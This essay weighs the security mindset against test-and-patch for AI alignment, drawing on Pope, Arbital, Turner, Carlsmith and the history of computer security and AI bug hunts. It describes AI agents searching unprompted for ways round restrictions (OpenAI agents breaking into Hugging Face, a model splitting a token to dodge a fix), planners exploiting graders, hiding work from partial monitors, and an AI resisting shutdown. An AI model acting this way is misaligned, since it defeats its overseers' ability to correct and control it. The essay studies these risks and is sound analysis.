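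A model is under less pressure to find flaws when it learns by imitating human examples. Training then favours only a close match to the examples, and the nearest thing to cheating is fitting them too closely, which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, considers fairly harmless. FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and low to medium for imitation. But imitation can only bring a model to about human performance.

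A trained model that makes plans can respond to a fix without further training, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split the authentication token. It has a reason to do so only when the fix blocks something it is pursuing. Its chances of getting around the fix also depend on how much information it has. With full access to a monitor's code, it can look for holes directly, but if it faces a single final check before release, it has only a rough idea of the tests and can't practise against them.

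Developers who choose among versions by their test scores tend to select for errors in the tests as well as for safety. Even if a test plays no part in training, its results may decide whether developers abandon a training run or change its settings, and FAR.AI compares the effect to researchers overfitting to a test set. Suppose a developer trains ten equally safe versions, and each one's safety score includes a random error with standard deviation s. The best of the ten scores overstates that version's safety by about 1.5s on average, and the best of 100 by about 2.5s. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. A fresh test of the winner removes the bias until the developer starts choosing versions by that test too. This selection adapts to fixes slowly, one round of development at a time, and developers can limit it by holding some tests back.

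### Pope's objections

Pope made his objections in reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. He thought the security mindset assumed that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He saw no reason to expect this, since most fields are unlike computer security and he thought machine learning was strange in its own way.

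Many of his examples concern changes that would ruin a cryptosystem but that a neural network tolerates:

- Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm. If a programmer moves the salt in a password system from before the hash to after it, the salt becomes nearly useless.
- Researchers can train copies of a model on several tasks, record how the weights change for each, and add the changes together to get one model that is good at several of the tasks. Subtracting a change makes the model worse at that task.
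- They can join parts of different models without retraining. The equivalent in cryptography would be to start encrypting a message with one algorithm and finish with another.
- A developer can double the size of a model or its training data, change nothing else, and usually get a model that works. Larger models also tend to learn faster and to be more robust.

These examples are good evidence that careless changes rarely wreck a neural network. They are weaker evidence about what a search for flaws would find, because none of the changes was chosen to do damage. Ford and colleagues showed that an image classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail after a much smaller change in a direction chosen to cause an error.

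Pope's main objection is that AI training has no attacker searching for flaws. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers drop the methods that fail and share the ones that work. Gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a training method, so a method that gives an AI human-compatible values 99 per cent of the time will continue to do so. Pope considered such a method very close to a full solution. He suggested getting closer by training several models and having them check one another, although models with similar training may share the same faults, as the 27 versions of one program did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

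This contrast is sound, and it explains why a failure rate can mean much more in training than in security. But the 99 per cent figure holds only for systems like those the developer measured. It could be lower for a more capable model, even with no adversary, because the new model meets situations that the old ones did not. The developer also has to find the one bad model in a hundred or be able to survive releasing it.

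Pope accepted that adversaries appear once a model is in public use, but argued that they are the users, not the model. ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations. A clever user could quickly get it to break them, but it did not steer ordinary conversations towards a jailbreak of itself. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it no longer holds for every model. Agents that work for hours on a task now sometimes search unprompted for ways around a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

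He also argued that good values cannot require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, yet nobody concludes that everyone has bad values. People try to avoid such conditions, and Pope thought it would be far easier to build an AI that avoids corrupting inputs than one that is immune to all of them. He gave GPT-4 an imaginary hospital scenario in which it could avoid such an input by turning off some cameras. In about a fifth of the trials it said it could not control the cameras. In the rest it turned them off about half the time, and it almost always said it would alert staff.

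These answers concern an imaginary case and came from a prompt that Pope had adjusted, so they show little about what a model would do in a real one. The comparison with people still weakens the demand that an AI behave well on every conceivable input. It is less useful when users are hostile, because an AI that has to read their messages can't avoid the inputs they choose.

Pope also doubted that the custom of proving expertise by breaking things would carry over from security. Everyone can see when a cipher has been broken, but people disagree about what counts as breaking an alignment proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines an innate love of humans, learned from happy faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he did not think Yudkowsky had broken it, because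 the objection relies on a disputed theory of what reward does to a mind. Such disagreements also make it hard to say when a patch has succeeded, which is a problem for both sides.

He added that the security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children with good values. A reader who lived with three small children replied that he should look into childproofing. The reply has merit, because a toddler who means no harm will still explore until it finds the one unlocked cupboard.

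### A harmless process can produce an adversary

The same reader distinguished security from ordinary software engineering by whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. He denied that the laws governing training think back, and the reader agreed. They disagreed about what training is likely to produce.

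Training searches a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well on a given objective and set of data. The search has no aims regarding the developer, though the program it finds may have some. The reader thought that most choices of objective and data would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they choose. Pope had already said that the real task was to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications, and that researchers had made enormous progress on it, mostly by starting from models trained on large amounts of text. He cited work on the language model RoBERTa, which learned shortcuts from a small set of further examples after a little of this early training, but tended to learn the grammatical rule after much more. The work supports his view that a model can fill gaps in its instructions sensibly, but it didn't test what happens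 when filling them badly would earn a higher score.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes one way a good score could conceal an adversary, an argument it takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose training comes across a model that understands its situation and wants influence for its own purposes. Performing well in training is a good way to get influence, so this model scores as highly as one that simply wants to do the task, and training based on the score would not favor either. Christiano said he did not know how often training would come across influence-seeking models. The argument does not settle that question and shows only that good performance would not rule such models out.

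*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that learning ability alone puts pressure on developers' assumptions. Developers rely on assumptions about the data, the learning process and what it tends to produce, but they also aim to build a system that learns better than people do. If an assumption is false, a good enough learner can discover this or something that follows from it, so the developers would be safer with a worse learner. They want the system to behave as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it towards behaviour that fits the facts. The essay concludes that the situation is adversarial even though nobody in it has hostile aims.

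One of the essay's examples is an experiment by the biologist Michael J. Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults. Some populations produced fewer eggs, while others took longer to develop or ate more of their eggs and young. Each of these changes reduced the number of adults, so selection did not favor the peaceful ones over cannibalism. Another example is a programming AI whose operator rewards good performance and penalizes any security hole he can see. If the AI writes a hole that the operator can't see, it receives full reward, and training reinforces the habit that produced the hole.

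The insects show that selection can find an unwelcome route with no opponent present. In the programming example, code without holes would also receive full reward, so training favours hidden holes only if they bring some advantage, such as faster code or less work. If they do, patching the visible holes leaves hidden ones as the easiest way to score well.

The essay's last step is the weakest. A commenter pointed out that an intelligent system might know that an assumption would fail in some future situation and either do nothing or tell people. The chance of harm by this route is the chance that the assumption is false, times the chance that the system discovers this, times the chance that it then acts on the discovery harmfully. Greater ability raises the chance of discovery but not necessarily the chance of harmful action, which depends on what the system is trying to do.

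The commenter also observed that a false assumption can do harm without being discovered, as in a badly designed reactor. The essay's author answered that the key assumptions are about the learner itself, for example that a system trained only to predict text will not learn to plan far ahead. But if that assumption is false, the planning is dangerous whether or not the system knows what its developers assumed. An assumption such as "the model can't escape this sandbox" is different, because a flaw in the sandbox does harm only when something uses it. The argument works for assumptions of this kind, provided that the model has a purpose that escape would serve.

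### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a model does have such a purpose, and its developers forbid the harmful ways of achieving it one at a time. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. The scores below are invented, but the order of events is much the same as in the article. The AI gives 100 points to giving people heroin, 98 to giving them cocaine, 95 to giving them a newly invented drug, 90 to paying somebody else to administer heroin, and 10 to telling jokes.

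In one hypothetical case, an AI plans to give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from that option, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the official list, it sets out to invent a new one. When they penalize all drugs that the AI administers, it looks for people it can pay to administer them instead. After they penalize that too, the best remaining option is to tell jokes, and the system passes every test. Then it becomes more capable and thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, which is worth 120 points. No penalty covers this, and by now the AI may be able to prevent the programmers from adding one.

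Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur. First, the system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that blocking one option leads it to a similar one. Second, there must be too many similar options for anyone to list. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can be sure that no other square is almost the centre. Third, the system must lack an exact account of what people value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need endless patches to tell good moves from bad.

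People subject to laws often look for loopholes, and at least one early AI program did too. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to keep some tonnage in the rear as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules allowed this, but players had hardly ever done it. For 1982 the organizers changed the rules to slow the swap. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

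Monitoring can have the same weakness as a list of penalties. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives the analogy of guards who start watching what prisoners do in office block 17. The prisoners then do useful work there and dig their tunnel in block 18, so the guards get more work out of them but the prison is no more secure. A partial view of a model's reasoning could have the same result, but only if the model is already planning something it needs to hide.

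In a comment on the Arbital entry, Christiano objected that reasonable people would not build such a system. He thought that "maximize X, minus a penalty for each bad way of getting X" looked doomed, and he took the problem as a reason to choose another design. The entry's author replied that advanced AI systems would probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options whatever their designers intended. Today's developers retrain models on examples of failures rather than writing explicit lists of penalties for a model to maximize against. How much the two approaches differ depends on what the model learns from the examples.

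Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that the system learn the pattern behind the patches. In the example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the owner adds a rule each time. The robot could instead infer from what the rules have in common that it should not break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalization, since it has to cover white vases in every room and every light. LeCun's trainable objective also relies on this ability to generalize.

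A commenter on Armstrong's proposal thought neural networks might naturally generalise from patches, because they tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours. Another commenter replied that the simplest rule is not always the one people want. If a person presses a button to reward an AI, the simplest explanation of the reward is that it comes from the button, and an AI that learns this will care about the button. Armstrong himself worried that the system might learn from its patches to manipulate the people who write them. He left open whether a manageable number of patches could teach a system most of the other patches people would want.

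Armstrong's suggestion would break the cycle if it worked, because a learned rule covers cases that nobody has listed. Developers can also test it by patching some failures, holding back others of the same kind, and checking whether the held-back failures disappear too.

### Planners set against graders

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some designs needlessly create a hostile search. In these designs, one part of the system, the planner, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. The planner aims only for a high score, so it has an incentive to look for plans that the grader overrates.

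Turner compared two boys whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One comes to care about working hard, while the other comes to care only about plans that his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher marks to plans that involve time near the teacher. He works a little less and spends more time at the gym. With enough intelligence, he might find a meaningless ritual that she would rate above any amount of honest work.

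The danger grows with the number of plans considered. If a grader wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000, a person considering ten bad plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a mistake. A planner that considers a million will find about 1,000, and will choose one of them if it scores higher than every good plan. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent planner, and about 90 per cent confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the planner. These are personal estimates, but they rest on the same reasoning that explains why attackers are hard to stop.

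Turner did not conclude that alignment is hopeless. People consider a few plans rather than searching every possible one for the plan they would rate highest, and they avoid lines of thought that they expect to mislead them. Turner wanted an AI to care about the result itself, as the first boy does, and he considered the conflict between planner and grader a product of the design. He objected to planners that aim at a grade, but not to using grades in training, where he held that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. FAR.AI's concern about reward models therefore remains even if developers take Turner's advice.

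One critic replied that Turner had only hidden the conflict, because an AI that truly values diamonds values them as it understands them, and the programmer may understand them differently. If the AI finds an odd way to satisfy its own concept of diamonds, the programmer will consider it an exploit even though the AI considers it a clever idea. The critic is right that a mismatch can remain, but an AI that cares about the result has no motive to look for the programmer's mistakes, unlike a planner that cares only about its score.

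In an essay on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related distinction between using a rule to filter actions and searching for the action that fits the rule best. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. A rule used as a filter can be good enough even if it is somewhat inaccurate, just as recognizing a cat in a photograph takes a less exact idea of a cat than drawing the most catlike image possible. The AI also needs to apply the rule correctly only in the situations it actually meets, not in every situation anyone could invent.

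Carlsmith conceded that an AI with a strong enough goal could still exploit a filter's flaws. It will favour whichever permitted action best serves that goal, and that may be one the filter should have stopped. He thought the outcome would depend largely on how many harmful routes are open to the AI. If there are thousands, ruling out every one that involves a lie may still leave many. If developers have closed off most of them by other means, an imperfect filter may be enough, which gives developers a reason to limit what an AI can do as well as to train it.

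### Keeping hostile searches from starting

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was the commenter described above who wanted very low failure rates even without an adversary. In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he listed several ways a powerful hostile search might never arise. People might agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Capable AI systems might not pursue explicit goals, much as people often don't. Human abilities might grow along with those of AI, so that no system is ever far ahead. Or developers might solve alignment for a small step in intelligence and use the resulting systems to help with the next step.

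Shah expected useful AI systems to learn common sense and human conventions, including caution, because a system that ruthlessly pursued one simple goal would keep failing at ordinary tasks. A system that is unsure of its goal also has reason to avoid extreme outcomes, since most of them serve only a few goals. He hoped early failures would be survivable and reveal dangers nobody had imagined. All this assumed gradual progress, and he said a sudden jump in ability would make him much less optimistic.

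Shah still thought any plan for powerful AI would need some security-like thinking, for instance because developers who rely on a detector to catch a hostile system early must be very confident in it. By the rule of three, showing that a detector misses fewer than one dangerous case in a million would take about three million realistic cases without a miss. Few developers could produce that many examples of a hostile system at an early stage.

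A reply explaining MIRI's position accepted much of this. MIRI's researchers did not expect to contain a powerful adversary either. As in Yudkowsky's dialogue, they traced the problem to strong optimization, and they thought that getting it wrong would likely create adversaries. But Yudkowsky also wanted a design that would stay safe if a system turned out far more capable than intended. Shah agreed this would be desirable but doubted it was worth the extra time.

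Pope wrote that researchers should look for approaches that do not create hostile intelligences, and he acknowledged that Yudkowsky wants the same thing but thinks it is much harder to achieve. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states this aim as a design rule: developers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them, even if they expect the search to fail. They may still keep a system off the internet, much as engineers put a containment building around a nuclear reactor even though they do not plan for it to melt down.

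An AI's search for ways to achieve its goal can include a search for ways around its safeguards. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, would have reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. Arbital describes problems with the obvious fixes. If the programmers make the AI want an off-switch to exist, it will still want nobody to press the switch. If they make it want people to be able to press the switch whenever they choose, it will want them not to choose to. If they make it want to shut down once somebody presses the switch, it may first build another AI to fetch the coffee. They could try to keep the AI from thinking about the switch, but any accurate picture of its surroundings would include the switch.

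Each repair fails because the AI still pursues one outcome above everything else, and Pope did not expect training to produce an AI like that. He pointed out that models learn best what appears most often in their data, which contains many examples of people acting on a mixture of ordinary values and almost none of anyone pursuing a single goal regardless of everything else. Carlsmith agreed that developers should avoid giving most systems long-term goals of their own, and thought many useful jobs, including watching other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, could be done without them. But customers will also want AI systems that pursue results such as profit over years, and those systems will sometimes do better by breaking a rule.

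## What finding and fixing holes has achieved in computer security

Computer security specialists have been testing and patching software against attackers for more than fifty years. If test-and-patch works against attackers who search for holes (flaws that let someone get past a system's protections), holes should become harder to find as testers fix them, and each fix should force attackers to look for something new.

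### How the tiger teams broke in

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, which meant relying on the computer to keep secret files from users not cleared to see them. It used "tiger teams", an early kind of red team, who logged in as ordinary users and tried to access everything else. Schell (1979) recalled in *Computer Security* that every team he had worked with found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

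On an IBM 370, the team asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. GCOS, a General Electric system that handled secret material at the Pentagon, copied part of its password list into memory during each login and left the copy where a user could print it. An intelligence organization then put a lot of effort into fixing GCOS, but the team got around the fixes and could also reach classified files on other computers in the same network.

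Honeywell's Multics had the best security design Schell had seen. It checked whether a user was allowed to make a request and then carried it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps. Multics also stored its passwords in scrambled form and compared scrambled versions at login, much as Yudkowsky's hash example recommends. This protection depended on the strength of the scrambling function, and the team copied a university's password list and broke the cipher.

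The team then added a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, to Honeywell's master copy of the operating system. It took up fewer than ten instructions among 100,000. The trap door needed a password, so ordinary testing would not set it off, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to customers. Honeywell later built a new Multics computer that corrected every flaw the team had reported. The team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had created.

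Paul Karger and Schell published the Multics findings in 1974 and reprinted them with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* in 2002. They concluded that a tiger team can show that holes exist but can never prove that none remain. Schell also gave practical reasons to doubt penetrate and patch. New testers kept finding new holes after earlier teams had found all they could. Fixes were often flawed, because the holes came from honest mistakes in difficult designs. Attackers could also practise on their own copy of a system before attacking the real one.

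Neither man thought the break-ins were useless. Honeywell had turned down an Air Force proposal to improve Multics because it considered the system secure enough, and the Air Force commissioned the attack to show otherwise. Honeywell later shipped a more secure version to all its customers. But these cases come from the early years of computers that many people could use at once, so they provide little evidence of how well patching works over decades. The designers of Multics had made security a main goal from the start, while the designers of the IBM and GCOS systems had overlooked simple kinds of misuse.

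### The small verified core

Karger and Schell's remedy was a security kernel, a small core that checks every attempt to read or change data. Its designers write the security rules, such as that no user may read a file above their clearance, as a mathematical model. They prove that no sequence of permitted operations can break the rules, and then show that the kernel follows the model. Because every request goes through the kernel, the rest of the system can contain bugs or even trap doors without exposing secrets, and an evaluator can check the kernel instead of trying to imagine every attack.

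*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that Honeywell's SCOMP earned the US Defense Department's highest security rating, A1, in 1985. The computer maker DEC developed a kernel for its VAX machines that did very well in an outside field trial.

An A1 rating required evidence that the design conformed to the model, but no proof that the program conformed to the design. On one early project, specialists had verified about two to six lines of code per working day. DEC's kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, so proving it at that pace would have taken very roughly 35 to 110 person-years.

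The models also left out some ways that secrets could leak. A program with access to secrets could signal to one without access by keeping the processor busy until an agreed moment. Designers could slow such leaks but not eliminate them. In 1985 John McLean, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, described an imaginary system that answered any request by downgrading every file to the lowest level of secrecy. He said this system satisfied the main theorem of the standard model. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but proving that a system meets a definition of security doesn't make it secure if the definition is poor.

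Few customers bought these secure systems. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. DEC conceived its kernel in 1981 but did not begin full outside trials until late 1989. By then the hardware was slow for its price and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations, and DEC cancelled the project. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over the rating below. Slow evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, which kept sales low and prices high. Banks and other civilian buyers also expected less capable attackers than the military did.

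Most of the industry kept patching because it was cheaper and good enough for its customers. That choice is weak evidence about whether patching can stop a determined attacker, since few customers were asking for that level of protection.

### Whether old code runs out of holes

In 2004, Rescorla gave a discouraging answer to the question in his paper's title, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* For three of the four operating systems he studied, he found no convincing decline in the rate at which people discovered holes. His data could not rule out that this rate stays constant for years in a given piece of software.

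Ozment and Schechter tried again with better records in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose the operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first, so if holes did not become scarcer there, they probably would not elsewhere. They traced 140 holes reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the versions that had introduced them. About 62 per cent had been in the code since the start of the study period. Reports of these old holes fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

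The improvement was slow. Half of the old holes that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only a logarithmic one fitted acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, as in the k/t curve in Ross Anderson's attacker model. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024 over 7.5 years. If the curve continued, halving the rate again would take about another 14 years.

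Nobody recorded how hard people were searching for bugs in OpenBSD. If they searched less over time, reports would have fallen without any gain in security, and if they searched more, the gain was larger than it looks. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with age, but newer code was not necessarily better than older code had been when it was new.

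Google (2024) reported a faster, exponential decline, in which the same fraction of holes disappears each year. If holes last 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, their density falls by a factor of e^(5/2.5), or about 7.4, in five years. Longer lifetimes from an outside study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. An exponential decline would cut the density by the same factor again in the next five years, while a logarithmic one would barely halve the rate in a decade. Exponential models did not fit the OpenBSD data.

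All these lifetimes are for holes that somebody found. In 2026 an AI model discovered a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, according to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*. The bug must date from about 1999, so it was probably in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied without appearing in their counts.

### Attacks that came back after a patch

A fall in reports would matter less if attackers could reuse holes that had already been reported. Project Zero, a Google team, studies zero-days, holes that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Stone (2022), a member of the team, counted 18 zero-days exploited in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of previously patched holes, and four were variants of zero-days from the year before. Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days in all of 2022, of which 17 were variants.

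Some patches blocked only the route the known attack took. In Windows and Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, attackers reached the original flaw by another path. An iPhone fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Other holes returned because later changes undid the repair. Stone (2022) also traced a hole in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it by 2022.

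This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy in ordinary software. Attackers choose which holes to exploit, and they prefer those where someone else has already done most of the work. Incomplete patches could therefore account for a large share of attacks even if they were only a few per cent of all patches, so the figure does not mean that 40 per cent of patches fail.

Stone concluded that the industry should patch better, since more thorough fixes and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days she had counted. She recommended finding the underlying cause of each hole, looking for similar mistakes elsewhere and asking whoever reported the hole to check the proposed fix. These steps go beyond blocking attacks one by one, but they still start from a failure that someone has found.

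In Google's 2022 figures, different attackers were also often using the same holes, and researchers were reporting holes that attackers had also found. Such overlaps would be rare in Anderson's extreme case of a million equally obscure bugs. In practice some holes are much easier to find than others, so fixing the easier ones deprives attackers of holes they might otherwise use.

A fix helps only once people install it. Beer (2022) described flaws in the graphics chips of many Android phones. The chips' designer had fixed the flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached phones from Google, Samsung and others. Attackers can also study a public fix to learn where the hole was. An AI developer can update a model for everyone at once if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

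### What changed when Android switched languages

Many of the most serious holes are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Multics had largely avoided one kind, the buffer overflow, where data runs past the end of the space reserved for it. Its programmers used PL/I, a language that required a maximum length for every string and enforced it. Much of the software written later used C and C++, which leave such checks to the programmer.

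Google's Android team began moving new code to memory-safe languages around 2019. One of these, Rust, checks programs before they can run and rejects most that could misuse memory. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's holes in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, and their number also fell. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that their share was below 20 per cent by late 2025.

The team had found one potential memory hole in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million. One case is too few for a precise estimate, but the Rust rate is below about one per million with 95 per cent confidence, which is still roughly 1,000 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find holes in it.

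Developers fixed that one hole before any public release. It was in code marked "unsafe", where Rust allows risky operations that programmers sometimes need. Android's memory allocator would also have made the hole impossible to exploit, by placing guard areas around the affected memory. Rust was the main protection, and the allocator and ordinary bug-fixing were the backup.

Google did not rewrite all the old code, and most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. A simple calculation shows why the number of holes fell anyway. Suppose programmers add 100 memory holes a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average before someone fixes it. The total settles at 250, however long the patching goes on. If programmers stop adding new holes and the average lifetime stays the same, the total falls to about 34 in five years.

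Patching looked futile for years partly because programmers kept adding holes as fast as others removed them. Google said its earlier methods, including automated bug-hunting, were useful but insufficient and treated symptoms. The programming language Rust rules out only one class of mistake, memory-safety errors, and by 2025 more than 80 per cent of Android's reported holes belonged to other classes. AI developers do not yet have an equivalent of Rust for jailbreaks. A later section examines attempts at formal guarantees for AI.

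### Why patching works against payment fraud

Banks rely heavily on patching even though thieves constantly adapt. Someone who steals a card number can spend only up to the card's limit. The customer or the bank can notice the purchases on a statement, and the bank can cancel the card and refund the money. US federal law limits a customer's losses from unauthorized credit card use to $50.

Thieves look for the nearest unblocked strategy. When banks introduced cards with chips, which are hard to copy, many thieves moved to online purchases, where the shop never reads the chip. Banks then added more checks to online payments.

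Card networks survive because they don't have to reduce fraud to zero. Suppose a network handles $1 trillion a year, earns $15 billion in fees and loses $1 billion to fraud. If a new trick doubles the losses for three months before the network blocks it, the extra cost is $250 million, which the fees easily cover. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds wherever each loss is limited, someone notices it and the victim can recover.

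A stolen military secret meets none of these conditions. The loss may be enormous, nobody can take the secret back, and the owner may never know it was stolen. The tiger team that broke into Multics, for example, erased the record of its break-in. Tricking an AI shopping assistant into giving a discount resembles card fraud, but tricking a model into helping with a biological weapon is closer to stealing a military secret.

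### What AI bug hunts found in 2026

Until recently, the number of skilled people limited how thoroughly anyone could search for holes. In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 holes in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 holes found in that first trial.

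Many of the 271 appear to have been minor flaws or extra precautions, as OODA Loop's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out. But Shi and colleagues had collected 1,630 Firefox holes over nine years, or about 180 a year, so the number found in this one trial would normally take about 18 months to accumulate. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

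The two trials repeat Schell's experience with new testers. Opus 4.6 had just searched the browser, and a stronger model found about twelve times as many holes. A tester may stop finding holes only because it has reached the limit of its ability.

Mozilla drew a more hopeful conclusion. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and expects defenders to be able to find them all. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that the stronger model was finding a known kind of flaw faster rather than finding a new kind. Holley had also wondered whether keeping up was possible, and in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* he recalls that a single such bug "would have been red-alert in 2025".

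Holes were still being found in large numbers across the industry in November. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed holes passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its July update. Its November update covered about 1,093, and its October update was even larger, according to myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026). Not all of the new finds are trivial. Kovacs's article *Google* (2026), which covers Google's own analysis, reports that holes found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

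These counts can't show whether Holley is right. If defenders suddenly search ten times as hard, they will find many more holes at first, whether few or many remain. A better measure would be the number of serious holes found per dollar or hour of searching, by a model at least as capable as the attackers'. If that number fell steadily and stayed low as newer models arrived, holes would be running out. Ozment and Schechter lacked this measure in 2006, and the 2026 totals don't include it either.

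By Anderson's reasoning, defenders gain from a better tool only while they are ahead in using it. Anthropic gave them such a lead by restricting Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations. The lead helps only if people can install the fixes in time. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos had found. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026) reports that some operators took their websites offline in October after flaws were discovered in PHP, a language that runs many websites.

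Hurried patches can also break things. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA), and Hendrix and Faler see signs that the rush to patch was to blame. But the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages, though the US director of national intelligence did attribute the NSA's outage to patching. AI developers take a similar risk when they retrain a model in a hurry, because they have less time to find out what else the retraining changed.

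### Cryptography as a hard case for both sides

Cryptography, the source of Yudkowsky's hash example, is often treated as the model of security done properly. Cryptographers publish their methods, state their assumptions and prove what follows from them. But the proofs usually show only that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem. Confidence that the problem is hard comes largely from a form of testing, in which very capable experts have tried for years to solve it and failed.

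In 1979, Schell warned against trusting a system only because no successful attack on it is known. Germany trusted its Enigma cipher machine for that reason during the Second World War, while Britain was reading the messages. The absence of known attacks is stronger evidence today, because researchers publish their attacks and gain prestige from them, but a new kind of searcher could still find holes that earlier ones missed.

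HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, the AI model Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves its key strength, as Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The model worked for 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64, a factor of 18 billion billion.

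A defender of test-and-patch can point out that the review process worked. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, so the failure harmed no users. A proponent of the security mindset can answer that two years without a successful attack had been poor evidence about what a stronger searcher would find. Both are right, and the case was easy because the attack came from researchers who published it before anyone depended on the scheme.

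The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, describes mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that already protect the internet. The two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and withheld the details, including the names of the algorithms. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and also saw no immediate threat.

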